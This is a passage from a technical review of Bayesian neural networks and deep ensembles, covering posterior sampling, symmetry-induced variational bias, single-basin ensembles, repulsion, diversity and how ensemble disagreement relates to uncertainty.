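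This is less likely in wider networks. Kobialka and colleagues calculate that, in a ReLU network with one positive input, M hidden neurons and no biases, all the neurons are inactive with probability 2^(−M), which is 50% for one neuron and about 0.1% for ten.

Sommer and colleagues addressed this by first training a deep ensemble and then starting one chain from each member. For these chains, 100 warm-up steps were enough, compared with 10,000 for the best randomly started chains. The table gives the average log density of the test answers for an average member, the ensemble, and the chains started from its members.

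| Dataset | One network | Deep ensemble | 10 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Bike sharing | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Concrete | −0.99 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 1.74 | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.08 |

On five of the six datasets, as few as ten samples did better than the ensemble. The region around a trained network therefore contains useful functions that the network itself does not represent. Some of the gain may instead arise because sampling can move a chain from a poor end point of training to networks that predict better.

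The variance of networks' predictions equals their average squared error minus the squared error of their averaged prediction, so one can estimate directly how much their functions vary. In Sommer and colleagues' experiments with tanh networks on the airfoil data, a random posterior sample had a typical error of 0.250 and the average over all samples had an error of 0.182, so the squares differ by about 0.029. A single trained network had an error of 0.252 and the deep ensemble 0.239, and the squares of these differ by only 0.006.

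By this rough measure, the sampled functions varied almost five times as much as the ensemble members. These chains started at random points, and Sommer and colleagues had removed those that did worse than a linear model. The estimate combines variation within and between chains.

Variation between chains and variation within each chain both contribute to good predictions. Sommer and colleagues found that the score rose with the number of chains and with the number of samples per chain. The prediction intervals were too narrow with few chains or samples, and their coverage approached the correct level as either number grew.

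They therefore argue against requiring R-hat to be near 1 across chains. Even in well-calibrated models, their chains differed substantially in predictive quality. They also found that averaging R-hat over all weights can be misleading, because the large variance within chains in the deeper layers hides the separation between chains in the first layer. They instead split each chain into four parts and compute R-hat between the parts, which tests whether the chain has settled but not whether it has found every function.

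This differs from Izmailov and colleagues' finding that chains largely agree in their predictions, but the networks and the amount of sampling were very different. The posterior of their ResNet-20 may be more connected, and their sampler, with trajectories of 70,248 moves, may travel further. When chains differ, each has explored only part of the posterior, even if their average predicts well.

### Gains within a chain and across chains

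*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trained starting points but replaces NUTS with a faster sampler, microcanonical Langevin dynamics. The particle moves at constant speed, and the gradient and random noise change only its direction. The method omits the acceptance test and relies on small moves to limit the error. Each chain takes 60,000 steps and needs 120,000 gradients, whereas NUTS used about 1.1 million in the same setting.

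The experiments compare one network, one chain, a deep ensemble and an ensemble of chains, so readers can see where the gains come from. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of the total gain from one network to the ensemble of chains that a single chain achieves.

| Data and number of weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of chains | Share from one chain |
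|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere, 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 | nearly 100% |
| MNIST, 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 | 14% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 | 94% |
| IMDB film reviews, 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 | 7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, one chain achieved little of the gain in the smaller convolutional network and nearly all of it in the larger one. This fits the idea that extra neurons connect regions of the posterior. Kobialka and colleagues likewise found that chains in small networks stayed in distinct modes, and that chains recovered more varied functions in wider networks.

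The other rows show that network size alone does not determine how much a single chain helps. The smallest network got almost all of its improvement from one chain, while one of the larger networks got almost none. In the film review network, single chains were hardly better than single networks, but their average was much better than the deep ensemble. Those chains must have made substantially different predictions, because averaging identical predictions would not have improved the score.

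These methods used the whole dataset for every gradient, which limited them to modest problems. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts the sampler to small batches and still uses an ensemble of chains to cover several modes.

### How copies bias a single Gaussian

A variational fit with an independent Gaussian for each weight minimises

KL(q‖p) = the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ | D), for θ drawn from q

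Here q is the Gaussian approximation and p is the posterior. The quantity is zero when the two match and large when q puts probability where p has almost none. Stretching a single Gaussian across two separated peaks therefore makes the quantity large, because q also puts probability between them.

Suppose the posterior for one weight is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at the sign-flipped copies −μ and μ. If the copies are far apart, the best Gaussian approximation covers one of them, and the KL divergence is log 2 (about 0.69). If μ is 1 or less, the best approximation is centred at zero.

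The point halfway between two copies is usually a bad network. If the copies differ only by swapping two neurons, those neurons are identical at the halfway point, as in the earlier example. If the copies also include sign flips, the average of all of them has every hidden weight at zero.

The advantage of moving there grows with the number of copies. If a layer has C well-separated copies, a Gaussian that covers one of them incurs a penalty of log C. A Gaussian in which all neurons have the same distribution, centred at zero, incurs none, because reordering the neurons or flipping their signs leaves it unchanged. For the three-layer tanh network with 2.58 × 10^54 copies, the penalty is about 125 nats. With 1,202 training examples, as in the airfoil data, the solution at one peak must fit better by about 0.10 nats per example to offset this.

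Kurle and colleagues identified this bias in 2021 and linked it to the tendency of variational networks to underfit and keep most of their weights close to the prior. They proposed breaking the permutation symmetry with fixed skip connections that give each neuron a different role.

The bias affects some variational fits more than others. When a narrow Gaussian starts at a trained solution, far from the other copies, small adjustments leave the penalty at log C, so the penalty does not pull the Gaussian towards the centre. Izmailov and colleagues started their variational approximation this way, which may be one reason it still reached 86.5% accuracy, but it was further from HMC than the deep ensemble was.

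Treating the weights as independent causes a separate problem because it discards their correlations. In the linear network described earlier, with M hidden neurons and slope β, every weight has a posterior mean of zero, and the data affect only the covariance β/M between each neuron's two weights. Independent Gaussians with the same means and variances would therefore give an average slope of zero for any β. Kobialka and colleagues found that samples from larger networks kept complicated correlations between weights even when individual weights looked like draws from the prior.

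### Averaging the Gaussian over permutations

Gelberg and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in 2024: average the Gaussian over all permutations, so that the approximation has the same symmetry as the posterior. With C permutations π, the new distribution is

q̄(θ) = (1/C) Σ q(πθ)

Since the posterior density is the same at every copy, the improvement in fit is exactly the increase in entropy:

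KL(q̄‖p) = KL(q‖p) − [H(q̄) − H(q)]

The term in brackets is between 0 and log C. It is log C if the copies of q do not overlap, which removes the whole penalty for choosing one copy. It is zero if all neurons have the same distribution, because averaging changes nothing. Training with this corrected objective therefore removes the artificial advantage of identical neurons. The sum has about 21 trillion terms for one layer of 16 neurons, so in practice one must estimate it from a sample of permutations.

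The averaging doesn't change the predictions of an already fitted Gaussian, since it adds only functionally equivalent networks. Any improvement must come from fitting a different Gaussian under the corrected objective. The new approximation covers all permuted copies of one solution but no other functional modes. Covering those requires fitting several Gaussians separately, which the next section discusses.

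### A few functional modes or many?

Wiese and colleagues found one or three functional modes in a small regression network, while Laurent and colleagues found no duplicates among 1,000 ResNet-18s. If the ResNet-18s had only three functional modes, each containing essentially one function, and training reached them with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, about 45% of the 499,500 pairs would have matched, or roughly 227,000. The regression network has 10 weights and each ResNet-18 has about 11 million, but the two studies also count different things.

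Wiese and colleagues count clusters, so networks that compute slightly different functions can belong to the same mode. Laurent and colleagues used a stricter standard and looked for pairs with almost no disagreement. The single mode in the regression experiment would also contain few such pairs, because posterior samples vary around it.

The ResNet-18s could in turn have few functional modes by the standard of Wiese and colleagues. All pairs of these networks disagree by similar amounts, which is equally consistent with one broad functional mode and with a very large number of separate ones.

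The HMC experiment is evidence for a broad mode, at least for the ResNet-20 it tested. R-hat was near 1 for most predicted probabilities, which means predictions varied nearly as much within one chain as across all three combined. If each chain had stayed in its own narrow functional mode, predictions would have varied much more between chains than within them.

The evidence is not conclusive, because about 9% of the probabilities had an R-hat of 1.1 or more, and these may belong to the images on which networks differ most. Three chains could also easily miss a rare mode. If 8% of chains reach a mode, there is a 78% chance that none of the three will reach it.

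## Does an ensemble gain from reaching different modes?

Averaging several networks usually gives better predictions than using one. An ensemble gains only if its members make different predictions, which does not necessarily require them to be in different basins. The common explanation, that ensembles gain because separate training runs reach different modes, conflates different predictions with different basins. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat this explanation in their 2026 review, saying that each member settles in its own basin, behind a high loss barrier, and so adds something the others lack.

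### Ensembles confined to one basin

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compares deep ensembles with ensembles whose members all lie in one basin, using five ResNet-20s in each. The method relies on a finding by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that copies of a network made after a short first phase of training stay linearly connected, even if they continue with different batches. Lion and colleagues trained one network through this phase, made five copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own order of examples. They made the copies after 10 of 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100, and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

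To check that the members shared a basin, they averaged all five sets of weights in random proportions and measured the resulting network's accuracy. It was within one percentage point of the members' average accuracy for the one-basin ensembles, but 54 to 72 points below it for deep ensembles.

The one-basin ensembles nearly matched deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 94.17% against 94.43%, but fell short on CIFAR-100 (75.92% against 78.15%) and Tiny ImageNet (59.83% against 62.85%). The gap on CIFAR-10 is small partly because a single network already scored about 93%, and averaging added only 1.02 points in the one-basin ensemble and 1.42 in the deep ensemble. On the two harder datasets, the one-basin ensembles gained only about half as much from averaging as the deep ensembles did.

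A simpler method did slightly worse. Lion and colleagues trained one network, then kept training it at a constant learning rate, saving a copy each time it had trained for another period as long as the original run. Ensembles of these copies reached 94.00%, 74.95% and 58.36%.

Fort and colleagues had already found that networks sampled near one trained solution disagree little. Lion and colleagues reply that such sampling starts from a finished network, whereas their copies separate early and have most of the training run to diverge. The earlier the copies split, the more they disagree and the less connected they are.

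Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) later found the same trade-off in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. Two networks from the same basin gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different basins. Smaller learning rates and larger batches made networks both more similar and more likely to share a basin, so sharing a basin may not be the cause of the similarity.

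*Flat oceans* (2026) gives another example of different functions in one basin. Most pairs of sibling networks had low loss along the line between them, but their outputs varied appreciably. The criterion for low loss was generous, since the loss could rise by up to ten times the average loss of the two networks.

### Moving a deep ensemble into one basin

Lion and colleagues then asked whether one basin could contain all the members of an existing deep ensemble. Reordering neurons would be the ideal way to move the members into it, because this leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged.

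They first matched four of the networks to the fifth, using the weight-matching method described earlier. Because this does not ensure that the four connect to one another, they also tried a version that aligns each network with all the others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all five sets of weights are averaged in random proportions.

| Data | No matching | Matched to one network | Matched to all networks |
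|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.7 | −25.8 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.2 | −44.9 | −41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.8 | −46.3 | −44.5 |

Joint matching helped, but the networks remained far from connected. This is weak evidence against the conjecture that all trained networks share one basin after reordering, because the search may have missed better orderings and these ResNet-20s were only 4 times the standard width. Matching had connected even pairs of ResNet-20s only when they were much wider.

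The other approach was distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's predictions. Lion and colleagues again started all members from one partly trained network, but gave each a different member of the deep ensemble as its teacher. Each new member minimized

0.8 × τ² × KL(teacher‖student) + 0.2 × cross-entropy with the correct labels

The KL term compares the two networks' class probabilities, computed from class scores divided by τ = 3. This division makes the probabilities less extreme, so they reveal more about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes.

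The distilled ensembles stayed in one basin, or close to it, and reached 94.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 77.56% on CIFAR-100 and 62.61% on Tiny ImageNet. They closed about 74% of the gap to the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 and about 92% on Tiny ImageNet. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, they were about as robust as deep ensembles. Distilled ensembles of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, closed less of the gap, with 33% on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on Tiny ImageNet.

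Distillation can also improve a network whatever basin its teacher comes from, so Lion and colleagues trained deep ensembles with the same distillation objective as a control. The table compares the average member's accuracy with the ensemble's, in percent.

| Data and training | One basin, average member | One basin, ensemble | Separate runs, average member | Separate runs, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
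| CIFAR-100, labels only | 73.53 | 75.92 | 73.44 | 78.15 |
| CIFAR-100, distilled | 75.33 | 77.56 | 75.20 | 78.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, labels only | 55.80 | 59.83 | 55.36 | 62.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, distilled | 58.69 | 62.61 | 58.65 | 63.29 |

Distillation hardly improved the deep ensembles, so Lion and colleagues conclude that the one-basin ensembles improved because they had absorbed knowledge from other basins. The members' accuracies suggest a more cautious reading, that the one-basin ensembles caught up because their members became more accurate, with no sign that the members complemented each other better. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the one-basin ensemble's accuracy by 1.64 points and its average member's by 1.80, so the gain from averaging fell from 2.39 to 2.23 points. The gain also fell slightly on Tiny ImageNet.

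In the deep ensembles, the members improved just as much, but the gain from averaging shrank from 4.71 to 3.22 points on CIFAR-100. Distillation may have made the separately trained members more alike, which would reduce the benefit of having them in different basins.

### Finding different functions and holding them

One basin may contain functions that ordinary training cannot find there. Separate basins could therefore matter to an ensemble in two ways:

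- **To hold different functions.** In this case, no set of networks within one basin could do as well as a deep ensemble.
- **To find different functions.** In this case, one basin contains a good enough set, but training discovers it only with help from outside.

The distilled ensembles lie within one basin and are almost as accurate as deep ensembles. This is evidence that an ensemble does not need functions from separate basins to reach such accuracy, at least for convolutional networks. It does not show that one basin contains the same functions as the deep ensemble, since two ensembles can be equally accurate and still differ on individual images.

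Ensembles trained without teachers fell well short on the harder datasets, and this is the evidence that other basins help with finding the functions. It covers only two ways of searching a basin, and a better search might succeed. Distillation is not a practical substitute because it requires training a deep ensemble first.

Useful ensemble members can also come from the low-loss curves between modes. In *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023) added the network halfway along such a curve to an ensemble of the two networks at its ends. For ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the halfway point was the most useful, and adding more points from the same curve helped little. The halfway network contributed something, but a small extra network could largely predict its output from the internal features of the two end networks, which means much of its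 function was already implicit in them.

### Adding the shape of the posterior around each mode

A deep ensemble represents each mode by a single point. If the gain came from approximating the posterior, also describing the region around each point should increase it. Wilson and Izmailov proposed doing this in 2020. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested it on film reviews, molecular properties and two image datasets, with ensembles of up to 20 networks.

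They trained 30 networks for each combination of model and dataset, then fitted a distribution over weights around each trained network in three ways. SWAG continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through. The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the final layer only, using the curvature of the loss. The third method reshapes that Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a trainable transformation that can produce non-Gaussian distributions. They also tested SWA, which keeps only the average of the weights that SWAG passes through and so gives a single set of weights.

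The table gives each method's average rank by the log probability of the test answers, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Networks in the ensemble | Plain ensemble | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Last-layer flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

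Local structure clearly helped a single network, but plain ensembles were best on average from ten members onwards. The main exception was the molecular data, where some ensembles with local structure stayed slightly ahead. SWA also overtook SWAG, which differs from SWA only in the spread it adds. Comparing ensembles of equal size gives SWAG an advantage, since in most of these experiments it stored about 100 extra sets of weights for each member.

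The ensembles with local structure were still slightly better at distinguishing out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones, but with ten or more members they made worse predictions on familiar data.

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples from each distribution made no further difference, and when they fitted each member's weight in the average, the weights were almost exactly equal. Shrinking the Gaussians helped. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the plain ensemble and the full-width version, especially with five or ten members. Sampling around each mode can therefore still improve an ensemble, but the spread needs to be narrower than the one that suits a single network.

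One reason may be that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member separately. Averaging makes predictions less confident, so well-calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) reports a related effect on CIFAR-10, where adjusting each member's confidence separately improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's.

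The result also seems to conflict with the experiments of Sommer and colleagues, in which sampling around the members of a deep ensemble improved its predictions on most datasets. Those experiments used much smaller networks and a sampler that varies all the weights, whereas Jordahn and colleagues used rough approximations, two of which change only the last layer. Their result is therefore evidence against these approximations in large ensembles, but we can infer little from it about what exact local averaging would achieve.

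### Pushing members apart

Nothing in ordinary training prevents two ensemble members from reaching the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes members apart. Each step of size ε changes member i's weights to

θᵢ + ε[∇ log p(θᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(θᵢ, θⱼ) / Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)]

where the gradients are with respect to θᵢ. The first term moves the member uphill on the posterior, as in ordinary training. The second uses a kernel k, which measures how similar two members are:

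k(θᵢ, θⱼ) = exp(−‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²/h)

The kernel is 1 for identical weights and falls towards zero as the weights move apart. Its gradient, (2/h)(θⱼ − θᵢ)k(θᵢ, θⱼ), points towards the other member, so subtracting it pushes member i away. With h = 1 and two members with one weight each, the push is about 0.44 when the weights are 0.5 apart and 0.0007 when they are 3 apart.

D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the method converges to the true posterior with infinitely many members, but this guarantee does not extend to an ensemble of ordinary size. The true posterior over weights includes all the symmetry copies, so members can still be copies of one another even if the method converges.

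An ensemble can easily satisfy repulsion between weights with reordered copies of one network. The two-neuron ReLU network from the opening section and its reordered copy are about 6.6 apart, so with h = 1 the push between them is about 10^−18. If both are at peaks of the posterior, they stay there and compute the same function. In their experiments, D'Angelo and Fortuin adapted h to the typical distance between members, which keeps the push from vanishing. But the push still depends only on the weights, so it is the same for a copy as for any other network at the same distance.

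The alternative is to apply the kernel to the members' outputs on a batch of inputs. The method computes how the outputs should change, then uses their derivatives with respect to the weights to convert this into a weight update. Two copies have identical outputs, so their kernel value is 1, the maximum, however far apart their weights are. When the outputs are exactly equal, the push is zero because it has no direction. But any small difference between them will grow if the push is stronger than the pull of the data, so copies are not a stable solution, whereas they are when the kernel is applied to the weights.

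Repulsion between outputs can miss differences between functions because it compares them only at training inputs. The functions ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the opening section agree at the training points x = 0 and x = 1, so the kernel treats them as identical although they differ beyond x = 1. Pushing the outputs apart at the training points can also worsen the members' fit to the data.

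In small synthetic problems, repulsion between outputs made ensemble members disagree, as intended, in the gap between two clusters of training data. Samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo disagreed there in much the same way, while plain ensembles and those with repulsion between weights were overconfident. The results for image classifiers were mixed. The table shows ResNet-32s trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. A detection score of 1 means perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar images, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

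| Ensemble | Accuracy (%) | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repulsion | 85.55 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Repulsion between weights | 85.90 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 84.89 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Repulsion between outputs made disagreement a better signal of unfamiliar images, but it lowered accuracy and made the entropy of the averaged prediction a worse signal. The entropy of the plain ensemble detected unfamiliar images best. On the easier Fashion-MNIST, this repulsion slightly improved accuracy and detection.

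### Why more disagreement can make an ensemble worse

The mixed results make sense in light of the relation between variance and squared error that the previous section used. To derive it, suppose M members predict f₁ to f_M for an input with correct answer y, and let f̄ be their average. Each member's error can be written as

fₘ − y = (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

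(1/M) Σ (fₘ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fₘ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

The cross term disappears because the deviations fₘ − f̄ add up to zero. Rearranging gives

ensemble error = average member error − diversity

where diversity is the variance of the members' predictions. Fredsgaard and Schmidt call this the ambiguity decomposition. It may seem to suggest that more diversity is always better, but that is true only if the members' average error stays the same. The ensemble's error is (f̄ − y)², which depends only on the average prediction, so spreading the members out helps only if it moves their average closer to the answer.

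The table shows possible outcomes for two-member ensembles. The classifiers predict the probability of the correct class, and the regression networks predict a number. The target is 1 in both cases.

| Case | Predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident classifiers | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| The same, pushed apart | 0.98 and 0.58 | 0.0884 | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
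| Hesitant classifiers | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same, pushed apart | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Accurate regression | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, pushed apart | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

For the confident classifiers, diversity rises by 0.04 but the average member error rises by 0.088, so the ensemble gets worse. A probability cannot exceed 1, so members that predict probabilities close to 1 can hardly differ more without lowering their average. The probabilities from hesitant classifiers can move up or down, and making them differ more may help or harm the ensemble. In regression, one member can predict too high and another too low, and the errors cancel.

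### Large networks and forced diversity

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found this pattern in 574 trained ensembles of image classifiers. They used four ways of encouraging or discouraging disagreement, one of which trains the members together on

average member loss + γ × diversity

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, a negative γ rewards disagreement, and a positive γ penalizes it.

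Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8s. It harmed 61% of the ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet-18s, and had no significant effect on another 29%. For three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.49% without the reward to 71.10% with it at γ = −0.5 and 70.16% at γ = −0.9. Penalizing disagreement improved or did not harm 74% of the large-network ensembles, but it harmed more than half of the small-network ones.

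Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to confident, correct predictions, which are much more common in large networks. No one knows during training which test images a network will get wrong, so a reward for disagreement affects correct predictions too. Most images on which disagreement rose were ones an ordinary ensemble had classified correctly. Two further results fit this explanation. Large regression ensembles could benefit from forced diversity, and forced diversity did less harm to classifiers trained to be less confident.

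Combining different architectures can also create disagreement, without necessarily making the members worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,400 such ensembles, each from four networks of similar performance. At a given level of member performance, these did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. Choosing better members helped far more, and the best ensembles were made of the best members, which hardly disagreed.

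This does not mean that agreement itself helps, since highly accurate networks necessarily agree on most images.

### Tuning the ensemble instead of its members

Like forcing members to disagree, letting them overfit slightly gives up some individual performance for the sake of the ensemble. Practitioners usually choose training settings that suit a single network, but an ensemble may do better with slightly overfit members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on images, molecular graphs, tables and text, with ensembles of four or eight networks.

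They first chose the strength of weight decay, once to get the best average member and once to get the best ensemble. The ensemble did best with weaker weight decay in three of the four tasks and with the same strength in the fourth. The benefits of choosing for the ensemble were modest. The error rate fell from 19.22% to 18.47% on the graphs and from 3.31% to 3.16% on the tables, but did not improve on the images.

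Early stopping gave more consistent results. Usually each network stops training when its own validation loss no longer improves. Stopping all members when the ensemble's loss no longer improved lengthened training and lowered the ensemble's error rate and loss in all four tasks. The members generally ended with a higher loss than under individual stopping.

Surprisingly, the members' disagreement, measured by mutual information, rose on the text, fell on the tables and hardly changed on the other two. The gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss must still widen whenever the first rises and the second falls. With cross-entropy, this gap depends on which answer is correct, but mutual information does not. An ensemble can therefore gain more from averaging even when mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, falls.

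This qualifies the case against diversity but does not overturn it. Members that are individually worse can form a better ensemble, provided that training optimizes the ensemble's predictions and does not reward disagreement itself.

### Can one larger network provide the same gain?

A single network should not be able to reproduce an ensemble's advantage if that advantage depends on having several hypotheses. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network of nearly the same overall performance. For each test image, it measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer set of similar images.

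Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18, and an image it classified badly leaves room for either method to do better. Abe and colleagues therefore compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with matching performance. The improvements from the ensemble and the wider network were about as similar as those within these pairs, so the ensemble did not seem to help on a special set of images.

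They also tested whether disagreement increases on shifted data, meaning images of the same classes from another source or with added corruption. For this they measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which gives

ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average member uncertainty

For example, members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each have an uncertainty of 0.18. The variance between them is 0.32, and the averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5.

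The variance was higher on shifted images, as the usual account predicts. But it was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average member uncertainty. Members disagreed more on shifted images because each member was less certain about them. These tests did not include images from new classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

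Accuracy followed the same pattern. Across many single networks, accuracy on familiar images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, and the ensembles followed almost the same relationship. An ensemble was more accurate on shifted images than its members, but no more accurate than expected of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions, partly because training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

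## What does disagreement between ensemble members say about uncertainty?

An ensemble can predict better than a single network and still estimate its own uncertainty poorly. Better predictions require only that the members' errors partly cancel. The members' disagreement matches the epistemic uncertainty of the Bayesian average only if they compute different functions, in the proportions that the posterior assigns to those functions. Separately trained image classifiers do compute different functions, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they match the posterior's proportions.

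### How often training reaches a mode

Each training run reduces the loss from a random start until it reaches a mode. The starts that lead to a given mode form its domain of attraction, which can extend far beyond the low-loss basin around the mode. The probability that a random start falls in this domain determines how often the mode appears in an ensemble. The mode's posterior probability depends instead on the height of the posterior peak and the volume of weight space around it. A mode with a large domain of attraction but a narrow low-loss basin attracts many training runs but contains little posterior probability.

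Suppose there are two functional modes, A and B, with equally high peaks and the same number of symmetry copies. If A's peak has nine times the volume of B's, the posterior probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Half of all random starts may still lead to B. Suppose also that, for some input, A predicts (0.9, 0.1) for two classes and B predicts (0.1, 0.9). The table shows the results for this case and for one in which training reaches A too often.

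| | Share of A | Averaged probability of the first class | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, posterior | 90% | 0.82 | 0.146 |
| Case 1, very large ensemble | 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 |
| Case 2, posterior | 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 |
| Case 2, very large ensemble | 98% | 0.88 | 0.034 |

The ensemble overestimates epistemic uncertainty by a factor of 2.5 in case 1 and underestimates it by a factor of 11 in case 2. Adding members does not correct these errors, just as adding chains does not help when the chains cannot cross between modes. Estimates from small ensembles also vary by chance. In case 2, five members have a 90% probability of all reaching A, which would make their mutual information zero.

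Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved the general result. If Q₀ is the distribution of random starts, mᵢ are the local minima of the loss and Θᵢ are their domains of attraction, then each trained member is in the limit a draw from

Σ Q₀(Θᵢ) δ(θ − mᵢ)

where δ again puts all the probability at one point. The proof assumes exact gradient descent in infinitely small steps and minima that one can list one by one. The minima of real networks usually form continuous sets, but Wild and colleagues note that the outcome still depends on the random starts.

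They also identify what separates this distribution from the posterior. Both come from choosing a distribution Q over weights that minimizes

average loss under Q + λ × D(Q, P)

where P is the prior and D measures how far Q is from it. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, D is the KL divergence and λ = 1, the solution is the posterior. Deep ensembles correspond to λ = 0, so nothing rewards spreading out around a minimum or keeps the proportions right. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

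### One peak or many

Ensemble disagreement differs most from posterior uncertainty when the posterior has a single peak. *Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Inversion Through Integrated Importance Sampling and Ensemble Methods* (2024) points out that every member then converges to the same point. Take the model f(x) = wx with a standard Gaussian prior on w, noise of variance 1, and one observation, y = 1 at x = 1. The posterior for w has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, so at x = 10 the standard deviation of the prediction is about 7.1. Every ensemble member ends at w = 0.5, so their disagreement is zero.

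Ensembles have a better chance of capturing uncertainty in neural networks because these networks have many solutions. The seismic study conjectures that in very high dimensions, the distances between basins may be so much larger than the basins themselves that exploring within each one hardly matters. Wilson and Izmailov similarly argue that predictions vary more between basins than within one, so a few networks from different basins can approximate the Bayesian average better than many from the same basin.

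This is compatible with the theorem, because Wilson and Izmailov consider how to use a small number of networks well, whereas Wild and colleagues describe what happens when the number grows without limit. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) supports the practical argument for networks that take a whole dataset as input and imitate Bayesian prediction in one pass. Sampling within basins removed some of the avoidable error, but less than an ensemble of separately trained networks did.

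No one seems to have directly measured the gap between training frequency and posterior probability in a large network. The earlier comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives indirect evidence, since the deep ensemble's labels matched the sampler's almost as often as separate chains matched one another. In that experiment, the distortion in averaged labels was therefore modest, but uncertainty estimates on individual images could still be far off.

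### Can the proportions be corrected?

One way to correct the proportions is to let members move between modes. Wild and colleagues added random noise to the training steps, which makes the distribution of end points converge to the posterior if training continues long enough. In another version, the members also repel each other. On eight regression datasets, the plain and noisy ensembles each had the best likelihood on three, and the repulsive one on two.

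They attribute this to the small number of members. In a one-dimensional illustration, they placed 20 members on a loss with 2,000 minima. With every method they used, each member stayed near the first minimum it reached because the noise was too weak to move it to another. A guarantee that assumes infinitely many members and unlimited training time therefore has little bearing on such an ensemble.

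The convergence guarantee for D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive ensembles has the same weakness. The repulsion depends on an estimate of how densely the members occupy each region. With enough members, the repulsion would push some out of a mode that training reaches too often, such as B in case 1. But five or ten members are too few to give a usable density estimate in a space of millions of dimensions, so the guarantee does not justify calling their disagreement posterior uncertainty.

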